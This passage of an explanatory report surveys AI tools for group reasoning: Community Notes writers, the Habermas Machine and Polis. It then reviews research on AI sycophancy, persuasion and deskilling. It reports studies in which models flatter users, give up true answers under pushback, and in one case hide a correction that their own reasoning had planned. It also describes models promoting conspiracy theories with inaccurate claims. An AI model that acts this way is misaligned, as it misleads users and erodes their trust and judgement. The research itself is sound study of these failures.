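Forethought proposes all five as ideas for others to build, but X's software already runs narrow versions of several. Notes appear on a handful of platforms, though not across the internet. A model scores AI-written notes on whether they address the claim without adding opinion, which is a small part of rhetoric highlighting. The Community Writer uses the outcomes of earlier notes on an author's posts to choose which posts to work on, but readers never see that record. It also traces provenance for a single step by comparing screenshots of a post with screenshots of the proposed source. If a note claims that a photograph is old, the source must contain exactly the same photograph.

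AI fact-checking depends on someone having done the original reporting or research. AI notes cite an average of 2.2 links each, and Purnell found that they draw heavily on Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes. AI checking won't replace these organisations, and it would have fewer sources if they closed.

### The Habermas Machine

Even if the ministry and the union accept the same facts, they still have to reach an agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built an AI mediator, which they describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

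It works with small groups, usually of five. Each member privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafts statements that the group might endorse, for example 32. Another model predicts from each member's paragraph how that person would rank the drafts, and the system uses the predicted rankings to run a simulated election. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner. The system writes new drafts that take the criticisms into account, and the members vote again.

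The voting rule favours drafts that most people can accept. Suppose that in a group of five, two members want the voting age lowered, two want it left alone, and one wants to try the change in local elections first. If the trial is everyone else's second choice, it would come last in an ordinary election, with only one first-choice vote. But the Machine's method compares the drafts in pairs, and the trial wins because it beats each of the others by three votes to two.

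To compare the Machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus for every statement that the group liked best. Group members preferred the Machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The Machine's statements were longer, which people tend to like, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges rated the Machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings of how well the statements included the minority's view did not differ significantly between the Machine and the human mediators.

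A 56 per cent share is a modest lead over amateurs, and it is little evidence of how the Machine would do against a professional. The human mediators also wrote only one draft, whereas the Machine can revise. In other groups, members preferred its revised statement to its first about two-thirds of the time. To check whether people simply liked whatever they had worked on longer, Tessler and colleagues gave some groups revisions from a version of the Machine that was not given their criticisms, and those revisions did worse.

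Across all the experiments, which involved 5,734 people in Britain, groups tended to be less divided after using the Machine, but groups whose members just exchanged opinions were not. A virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population produced similar results.

In a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report that the simulated election contributed more to the Machine's success than any other part. They also acknowledge that the Machine gave minorities about their fair weight at first but too much after it received the criticisms. They point out that whoever runs the system can deliberately favour minorities by adjusting the voting rule, which makes the choice of rule a political decision.

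Critics object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted people to organise discussion around reaching consensus, and Palomo Hernández's argument that the choice of training data and target builds in a particular idea of what discussion is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, favours using AI to strengthen the human relationships in a debate. Members of these groups wrote to a machine and never had to face each other. That may be fine for agreeing on a paragraph about the voting age, but a ministry and a union have to work together after a strike ends.

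### Mapping disagreement in large groups

Public consultation can be very slow. American officials, doctors and patients took 20 years to work out fairer rules for allocating donated kidneys, though people praised the result. Tessler, Evans and colleagues hope that AI could let far more people take part without losing the discussion. So far, the Machine has supported such discussion only in small groups.

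Polis, an older online tool, already handles large numbers of people. Participants post short statements and vote on each other's. The software sorts voters into camps by how they voted, then highlights the statements with support in every camp. A simple way to find these is to multiply the camps' levels of support. If 90 per cent of one camp and 20 per cent of another agree with a statement, it scores 0.18, while a statement with 60 per cent support in each scores 0.36. The size of the camps doesn't affect the score.

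Polis uses similar logic to Community Notes, but it doesn't have to choose one statement over the others. It can show a government where people disagree, which critics of the Habermas Machine might prefer. Its weakness is that votes on separate statements reveal little about people's reasons, and participants don't have to respond to each other's reasons.

Both tools are limited by how much attention people can give them. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI has made the mediator's work much quicker but not the participants', who still have to read, write and come back. Its solution is to have AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but it moves the tool much closer to automation. People who only approve what their representatives have agreed may also miss the change of mind that came from reading other people's arguments.

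### Negotiating a deal and checking that people keep it

In the Habermas Machine's experiments, nobody lost money or power by endorsing a statement. Real negotiations are harder because each side has reasons to hide what it would accept. To address this, Forethought proposes a neutral AI that takes confidential input from both sides.

Suppose the union would call off its strike for a payment of £200 per teacher and the ministry would pay up to £500. If both are honest, the AI can split the difference at £350. But if the union says it needs £400, it gets £450. If the ministry also bluffs and says it can't go above £300, the AI finds no possible deal and the strike goes ahead. With confidentiality, neither side has to fear that the other will learn its limit, but both are still tempted to lie to the mediator. The Habermas Machine uses rankings partly because they make it harder to gain by exaggerating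 how strongly one feels, but they don't remove the temptation either.

AI might be more useful for finding terms that neither side has considered. Forethought suggests having AI explore a very large range of agreements and work out what different coalitions would think of each. If the ministry cares most about keeping primary schools open and the union cares most about ventilation, a deal on both could be worth more to everyone than any payment.

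To help groups keep agreements, Forethought proposes AI arms inspectors that could examine a secret site and report only whether it complied with a treaty. It also proposes AI that would enforce parts of a treaty by itself. Both remain proposals in its account. Automatic enforcement could commit people to a bad agreement before they know enough to choose well, and cartels could use the same monitoring.

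Before relying on an AI inspector, governments would need to know how often it catches cheats and how often it raises false alarms. If ten of the 1,000 data centres covered by a treaty were cheating, an inspector that caught 90 per cent of cheats and wrongly accused 2 per cent of honest sites would raise about 29 alarms, about 20 of them false. Each false alarm could damage the trust the treaty depends on, unless people can investigate further without exposing the site's secrets.

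### When people agree on something false

Community Notes and the Habermas Machine both select statements that people with different views will accept, which are not necessarily true. Early in the pandemic, when hardly anyone realised how much ventilation mattered, raters of every party might have dismissed a note saying that schools should open their windows. X also withholds notes whose support comes mostly from one side, even if most raters liked them, so a correct note can fail because one side rejects it.

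The notes that appear seem accurate, at least where good sources exist. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97 per cent of notes about Covid-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. In the experiments by Wojcik and colleagues, people who saw the selected notes were less likely to believe the misleading claims. So agreement across camps is a useful filter against partisan errors, but it doesn't protect against errors that the camps share, and a coordinated minority can abuse it. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5 to 20 per cent of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes of their choice.

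The difference between agreement and truth may matter more when AI writes the notes. SpaceXAI trained one of the Community Writer's two models on what people had found helpful, and the deletion program can remove a note after as few as three ratings. If raters share a blind spot, the model will learn to avoid notes that challenge it, and the deletion program may remove a true but unwelcome note before anyone has time to check its sources. Auditors could measure this by having specialists judge a random sample of both deleted and published notes.

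The objection is weaker when the question is about values, such as how to weigh lost schooling against illness. An agreement that both sides freely accept may then be the best answer available. Most real disputes mix facts and values, so it would make sense to check the facts before asking a mediator for a compromise. Otherwise a group could compromise between a correct infection figure and a wrong one.

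### When people don't want to know

Sourbut's comment on Forethought's article also raises the more basic difficulty that good group reasoning needs people who are both able and trying to find the truth. He suspects that most of the problem is that people aren't trying. Much of what they say about distant events, and even believe, serves to maintain their alliances. He calls this "tribal cognition", and someone reasoning this way has no use for a tool that traces a claim to its source.

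He doesn't think motives are fixed, though. People retreat to their own side when they feel threatened, and also when the truth is too hard to find. A lot of fake material may not convince anybody that it is true, but it can persuade people, correctly, that they can't tell what is real. If that is a large part of the problem, easy and reliable checking would give some of them a reason to try to find the truth again, but it wouldn't if fear matters more.

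Community Notes avoids some of the difficulty because readers don't have to look for the truth. The note appears under the post whether they want it or not, and on average they share the post less. Partisan motives can even help, because contributors are more inclined to flag and rate posts they disagree with. Each camp therefore checks the other's claims for mistakes, and the scoring model then filters out most of the merely partisan contributions. Even so, in Purnell's data X showed only 5.7 per cent of the political notes that people wrote, compared with 15.8 per cent of those that AI wrote. This suggests that a neutral tone helps some corrections win approval from raters who would reject the same point from an opponent.

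Tools that need active cooperation have no such advantage. The people who used the Habermas Machine had volunteered to spend an hour on it, and Tessler and colleagues say that the system depends on participants contributing in good faith. A union leader facing re-election may win more votes by being seen to fight than by signing a sensible compromise. A fairer test of AI mediation would recruit people who have something to lose by agreeing, and would count refusals to take part as failures.

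## Whether AI assistants steer their users away from the truth

Community Notes and the Habermas Machine need the approval of people who disagree with each other, but a personal assistant needs the approval of only one user, who may be pleased to be told they are right. Sycophancy is the best-studied way an AI can steer people away from the truth. A company or campaign can also instruct an AI to persuade users of its own view.

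### How training on approval produces flattery

When developers train an assistant on people's choices between answers, they commonly use those choices to build a second model, called a preference model, which then scores the assistant's answers. Developers now use other methods too, but human feedback is still central, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*

A slight preference for agreement can grow during this process. Suppose raters compare two equally accurate answers and pick the one that agrees with the user 55 per cent of the time. In the standard method, the agreeable answer's score is higher by the logarithm of those odds:

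ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) = 0.20

If training runs to completion, it multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.20/β), where β is a setting that limits how much training can change the assistant. If β is 0.1 and the assistant originally gave each answer half the time, it ends up giving the agreeable one 88 per cent of the time.

Users' ratings of finished products can have a similar effect. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used different instructions to make four versions of the model GPT-5.4-mini. When a simulated user kept disputing its answers, the version instructed to put accuracy first was right 81.9 per cent of the time, the ordinary version 59.6 per cent and the most flattering version 8.7 per cent. Then 398 people each used one of the versions to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. These users rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying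 than the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. But they did not rate the flattering versions clearly above the ordinary one. A company that followed these ratings would reject the most accurate version, but would have no reason to make its assistant more flattering.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. One poster had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.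 The most popular human reply said that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home.

Cheng and colleagues tested how such answers affect people in three experiments with 2,405 participants, expanding on the two in their 2025 preprint. In the most realistic one, 800 people talked to an AI about a quarrel from their own lives, and the AI either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, those whose AI endorsed their actions rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the AI more, rated its answers about 9 per cent higher, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

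In another of the experiments, labelling the advice as coming from an AI didn't protect people. Participants thought less of a reply when they believed an AI had written it, but the reply affected their judgement just as much.

These experiments compared flattery with disapproval, without a control group that received no advice. A one-point gap in confidence between the two groups could therefore come entirely from flattery, or half from flattery raising confidence and half from disapproval lowering it. The results show that the AI's attitude matters, but not that people would have judged better without the AI.

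In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared people who used AI with people who did not. About 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as investing money, giving money to a stranger and forecasting the stock market. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after chatting with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The AI was sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who used AI ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. AI users were also 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 experts who predicted the result, 82 per cent had expected AI to push people further apart.

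Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect flattery and allow for it. If an assistant usually offers six arguments for a user's idea and four against, the user can take an even split as a sign that the idea is weaker than most. This explanation fits two other findings. When people used a version that the researchers had made more sycophantic, their views no longer converged, though they didn't diverge either. Views also converged less among people who rarely used AI, who would know less about its tendency to flatter.

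Users can't make this allowance if they don't realise that the AI is choosing its evidence to suit them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this with a game in which 557 people had to work out a rule for sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three had to be even. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" becomes more confident on seeing 8-10-12, even though it fits both rules.

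Suppose 100 people each think there is an 80 per cent chance that the rule is "going up by two" and a 20 per cent chance that it is "even numbers". Eighty suggest the first rule to the AI and 20 the second, and the AI gives each an example that fits their suggestion. If one in ten sets of even numbers happens to go up by two, 82 people see a set that does. They assume the AI chose it without regard to their guess and, reasoning correctly from that assumption, become about 98 per cent sure that the rule is "going up by two". The other 18 rule it out. The group's average belief in that rule is still 80 per cent, so the group has learned nothing overall, but most of its members are now almost certain of a rule that is wrong.

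In the experiment, 29.5 per cent of people found the rule when the examples were random sets of even numbers, compared with 5.9 per cent of those using the ordinary chatbot. A real assistant often lacks the right answer too, so it can't always supply unbiased examples. But it could look for cases that would prove the user wrong. For example, it should show a minister who thinks closing schools works the countries where it didn't.

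### How current models respond to pressure

In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), one AI plays a stubborn, mistaken user who argues with another AI for up to 25 turns. Each conversation starts with a question that assumes a falsehood or a stereotype. The table shows how often four commercial models ended up asserting the falsehood or stereotype.

| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
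|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% |

Few people would argue for 25 turns, so the five-turn results are probably a better guide to ordinary use. The false-fact figures include the 2 to 8 per cent of questions that a model did not answer correctly at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the conversations, which may have affected its own score.

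Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's written reasoning, the correct position still appeared there in 50 to 89 per cent of the failures they analysed, so ignorance doesn't explain most of them. In one conversation, DeepSeek's model eventually agreed that traffic lights detect cars by weight. Its reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out.

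A model's sycophancy ranking depends heavily on how the user objects. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven models moral questions and then challenged their answers. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often than when simply asked again, but a mild challenge with no opinion added only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. A single sycophancy score would also hide whether a model was right to change its answer. On arithmetic problems, one model reworked its answers and corrected them, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any working.

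Researchers disagree about whether sycophancy is declining. Anthropic says it has been declining across model generations. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models, including recent ones like Claude Fable 5.1, and found that all of them favoured the user's side, with no clear trend since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that Google's Gemini models got worse between versions 2.0 and 2.5, then returned to about their earlier level in 3.0. These tests measure different things, so all three findings could be correct, but they give no reason to expect the problem to disappear by itself.

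### How far AI can change people's minds

Sycophantic answers reinforce what users already think, but AI can also change their minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. A conversation moved people's views by about 9 points out of 100 on average, and by about 16 when the researchers combined the most persuasive methods.

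Model size mattered less to persuasion than many people had feared. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that ten times more computing power added about 1.6 points. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual made less difference. A campaign therefore wouldn't need the largest model or personal data on every voter.

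The instruction that made models most persuasive was to give as much information as possible. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on this research, reports that each checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of opinion change, or about 6 points for a message with 20 claims. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. With the most persuasive combination of methods, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate.

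*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion during real election campaigns. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters almost 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, models moved opposition voters by about 10 points. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later. In all three countries, the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents.

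In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. But people in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paying attention, whereas voters at home can stop reading. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warns that results could differ in real campaigns.

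### Whether persuasion favours the truth

The case for AI aids depends on true claims having an advantage over false ones, because otherwise better tools would help liars as much as honest people. The most encouraging evidence is *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to their reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated about 99 per cent of a sample of the AI's claims as true.

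The conversations seem to have changed people's minds mostly through facts. In a follow-up, they largely stopped doing so when the AI had to argue without facts or evidence. Lin and colleagues similarly found that models were much less persuasive about elections when they could not use factual claims.

But a false claim can look like a fact to someone who doesn't check it. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The model was about as good at promoting the theories as at debunking them. A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase in belief. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

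The truth therefore seems to have an advantage when something stops the AI from inventing evidence. A model arguing for a false theory then runs out of material sooner than one arguing against it. This is encouraging for tools that check every claim against a source, but less so for general chatbots, whose owners can change their instructions without telling users. An AI that is strictly accurate can still mislead people by choosing only the facts that support one side.

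### What Anthropic found in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often assistants mislead people in everyday use. To estimate this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They used AI classifiers to look for three ways a conversation might harm a user's judgement. The rates below are Anthropic's reported figures for severe cases.

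| What the conversation might distort | Example | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a user's belief that the government is plotting against them | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | A user relies on Claude to decide what is right or wrong | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A user hands over many personal decisions to Claude | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each category. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Claude rarely invented false beliefs and more often confirmed ones that users brought to it. Many of these users kept coming back for more confirmation.

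These rates measure the potential for harm. The researchers found signs that users had adopted or acted on false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that they had acted in ways inconsistent with their values in 0.018 per cent. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then regretted it. The true rates may be higher, because people don't always return to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong. But when cases are so rare, even a low rate of false positives could inflate the figures substantially. If the classifiers wrongly flagged just 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe distortions of reality, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the cases in that category.

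In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but not when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Such ratings could help an unreliable tool keep its users' trust, which is how trust lock-in starts.

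Sharma and colleagues also checked whether a preference model would reward harmful answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to produce such answers, generated several replies to each, and selected the ones the preference model scored highest. The selected replies were about as likely to be harmful as the rest, so the preference model did little to encourage harmful answers or filter them out.

Between late 2024 and late 2025, potentially distorting conversations became more common among those that users rated. The increase may reflect a change in Claude's behaviour, in who gave ratings, or in what they were willing to discuss. The study also doesn't compare Claude with friends, search engines or horoscopes, which can confirm false beliefs too.

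### Testing whether users end up better informed

The most direct test is to ask people about facts before and after they use a tool. A ministry could ask volunteers how likely they think each of 20 statements about school closures is to be true, randomly assign them an AI, a search engine or nothing, and ask again immediately afterwards and a month later. Half the statements should be false, because otherwise a tool that makes people believe more of everything would seem to improve their knowledge. If average belief in the true statements rises from 60 to 75 per cent and belief in the false ones from 40 to 50, the gap between them has grown by only 5 points, whereas a test using only true statements would show a gain of 15.

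*Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau et al., 2025) reports randomised trials with 2,858 people in Britain. Talking to an AI about political issues increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones about as much as searching the internet did. This is good news about ordinary chatbots, but it also suggests that they add little to what a search engine offers. Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks with correct answers also test whether AI steers people away from the truth, though they measured the quality of a decision rather than what people remembered later.

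Researchers can also ask a model the same question on behalf of people with opposing views. Conlon and Schwardmann sent each model the same 30 decisions from users leaning each way. Naveed and Fain used an existing set of personal disputes, each described once from each side, to see how often a model told both people they were not at fault. If only one person in each dispute can be in the right and a model sides with both in 40 out of 100 disputes, at least 40 of its 200 verdicts are wrong. The ministry could try this by describing its own dispute to an assistant, first as a minister and then as a union leader.

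Comparing topics in which the developer has an interest with topics in which it has none would also be useful. Suppose company A's assistant rates A's products 7 out of 10 and B's products 5, while B's assistant rates them 5 and 6. A's assistant favours A by 2 points and B's favours B by 1, so at least one is biased. Independent experts could rate the products to help show which. The same method would work for questions about AI regulation or a lawsuit against the developer. None of the experiments above tested for bias towards the developer. Epoch AI's finding that models prefer their own work to better work by people is related, but it doesn't show whether they favour the companies that made them.

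## Whether relying on AI weakens people's own thinking

An AI that always told its users the truth could still leave them worse at thinking for themselves. People use the word "dependence" for at least four different problems, and evidence of one can be poor evidence of another. The table illustrates each problem using the example of an official who forecasts demand for hospital beds.

| Problem | What happens to the official | What would show it |
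|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Passes on a wrong total that they could have caught | Slipping known errors into the AI's answers and counting how many people accept them |
| Deskilling | Could once make the forecast by hand and no longer can | Testing people without AI before and after months of use, alongside others who never had it |
| Never learning | Joined after the AI arrived and never learned to make the forecast | Giving AI to a random half of a group of learners, then testing everyone without it, preferably weeks later |
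| Having no backup | Can't work when the AI fails, or can't tell that it has failed | Switching the AI off or corrupting its data without warning, and seeing whether the office copes |

An official can have one of these problems without the others. For example, an official may pass on a wrong total because it is late on a Friday, even though they could easily do the sum. Forgetting how to do the sum may never cause them trouble if a colleague still knows how. An experiment can detect overreliance in an afternoon, but deskilling may take months or years to appear.

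### Thinking less while the AI is on

Some of the most widely quoted research measures how hard people think while using AI. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who use AI in office and professional jobs and collected 936 examples of its use. People who were more confident in the AI for a task reported thinking less critically about it, while people who were more confident in themselves reported thinking more critically. Participants' effort also shifted from producing material to checking and combining it.

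The survey relies on people's own accounts of their thinking, and it can't show what caused what. People may trust AI most with easy tasks, which need less thought anyway. And people often use a tool so that they can think less about one task and have more time for another.

For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 55 students and university staff write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. According to a November 2026 review from Stanford by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 83 per cent of those who used ChatGPT couldn't quote anything from their own essay, compared with 11 per cent of the others. Brain recordings also showed weaker connections between regions in the ChatGPT group.

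The study does not prove that AI damages the brain, although it became famous for supposedly doing so. People unsurprisingly can't quote sentences they didn't write, and a brain that does less work during a task has not necessarily lost the ability to do it. The most relevant part was a later session in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, but only 18 people took part. Critics have objected to the small sample and to how the researchers analysed and reported the brain recordings.

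### Learning less

The evidence is better on whether AI stops people learning in the first place, because researchers can randomly assign students to use it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. The trial covered about fifty mathematics classes and four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with "GPT Base", which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used "GPT Tutor", which drew on teachers' guidance and gave hints instead of answers. The rest practised without AI.

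GPT Base raised students' practice marks by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor raised them by 127 per cent. When the researchers then tested everyone without AI, students who had used GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI. GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm, but its users did no better than students who had practised without AI, as KQED, an American public broadcaster, pointed out.

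A school that looked only at practice marks would have judged both tools a great success. Anyone buying an AI aid faces a similar problem, because employers usually see only the work people produce with it. But the trial covered one school and one subject, and used a model that companies have since replaced many times.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among adults who already knew how to program. They gave 52 programmers, more than half with at least seven years' experience, two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. All then took a quiz without AI, on which the group with the assistant averaged about 50 per cent and the other group about 65 per cent. The group with the assistant also wasn't clearly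 faster at the tasks.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill programmers need for checking code that an AI has written. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned.

How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal. Twelve people had it write most of the code or repeatedly fix their mistakes, and they averaged 33 per cent on the quiz. Another 12, who asked it to explain the code or the ideas behind it, averaged 69 per cent, about the same as people without AI. But people chose how to use it, and the more curious ones may have asked more questions and learned more. The quiz also came too soon to show what anyone would remember a month later. Anthropic, where Alex Tamkin works, has a commercial interest in the opposite result, which makes this one a little more credible.

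Shen and Tamkin had trouble creating a group that didn't use AI. In their first trial run, 35 per cent of the people told not to use it used it anyway. About a quarter still did after clearer warnings, and the researchers eventually recruited from another website and recorded people's screens.

Other trials have had mixed results on whether AI harms learning. Walker and colleagues describe one in which 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT. Those without it did better on a surprise test 45 days later. They had also spent 5.8 hours preparing, compared with 3.2 for the ChatGPT group, so the extra study time may explain the difference. The result is still relevant because saving time is one of the main reasons people use AI.

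In another trial, by Contractor and Reyes, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical subject, and those with AI knew more about it immediately afterwards and a week later. The gains lasted better among students who used the AI for explanations than among those who used it to draft an essay. In Sierra Leone, teachers built an AI study tool into half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, and scores rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, that would lift an average pupil above about 60 per cent of those taught in the usual way.

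Rismanchian and colleagues studied real schoolwork using 3.2 million records from an American mathematics website. They compared text problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. In supervised tests, their odds of answering text problems correctly fell by about a quarter relative to graph problems. That would lower a 70 per cent chance of a correct answer to about 64 per cent. The study wasn't a randomised trial, but few other changes would have affected one kind of problem and not the other. Rismanchian told a reporter, in an article carried by FutureEd, that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science.

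Walker and colleagues found strong evidence about cause and effect in only 52 of 1,686 papers on AI in education. Those 52 suggest that students tend to learn more when AI explains things than when it does the work for them, but neither use consistently helps or harms. None shows whether gains in learning last over the long term. Most of the newer trials also involve university students, and an experienced official reading an AI's briefing is in a different position from a student doing algebra.

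### Giving up sooner

AI might also make people less willing to try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials of this with 1,222 Americans. Everyone solved problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar with the solution to each problem already loaded. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, and anyone could skip a problem. The table shows the results for those three problems.

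| Trial | People analysed | Solved, after losing AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved too few practice problems, but weak students with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26 per cent of the people without AI and only 3 per cent of those with it, so the remaining people without AI were probably better at fractions than those with it. In the second trial, the researchers screened everyone before AI was available, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6. That trial's difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

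The harm was again concentrated among people who asked for answers. In the second trial, 61 per cent of those with AI said they had mainly done this, and that group solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who had never had AI. The groups had done about equally well before the AI appeared, so the gap is less likely to be due to weaker people being more inclined to ask for answers.

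People don't forget how to multiply fractions in fifteen minutes, so this isn't deskilling in the ordinary sense. Some of the loss may come from having practised less. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers also change how long people expect a problem to take, which makes working alone feel slow, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. A more mundane explanation is that people on a flat fee were annoyed when the help was taken away. Annoyance would fade by the next day, whereas a change in habits might grow with use. The trials can't distinguish between these explanations because they tested people immediately.

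### Losing a skill one already had

There is much less evidence on deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined records from four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. It ran on some days and not on others, so the researchers could look at how doctors performed without it once they were used to it.

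In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors performing colonoscopies found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, the figure was 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 of the procedures. If the detection rate of doctors this experienced can fall by a fifth in three months, people in most professions have reason to worry about losing skills too.

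But Poland also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggested that the heavier workload might explain the fall. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything.

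Another reason for doubt is that even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before they had any AI. Lost skill could explain that drop only if the AI failed to make up for it, whereas a change in the patients or the workload would lower detection rates both with and without the AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed, which is also reassuring. The study is a good reason to investigate deskilling, but it doesn't establish that AI caused any.

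If the fall was real, other trials of this software may overstate its benefit, because they usually compare AI-assisted colonoscopies with unassisted ones during the same period. In Poland that comparison would show AI raising detection from 22.4 to 25.3 per cent, although the doctors had a higher detection rate than that before AI was introduced. A ministry testing an AI aid should therefore measure how well its staff perform before they first use it.

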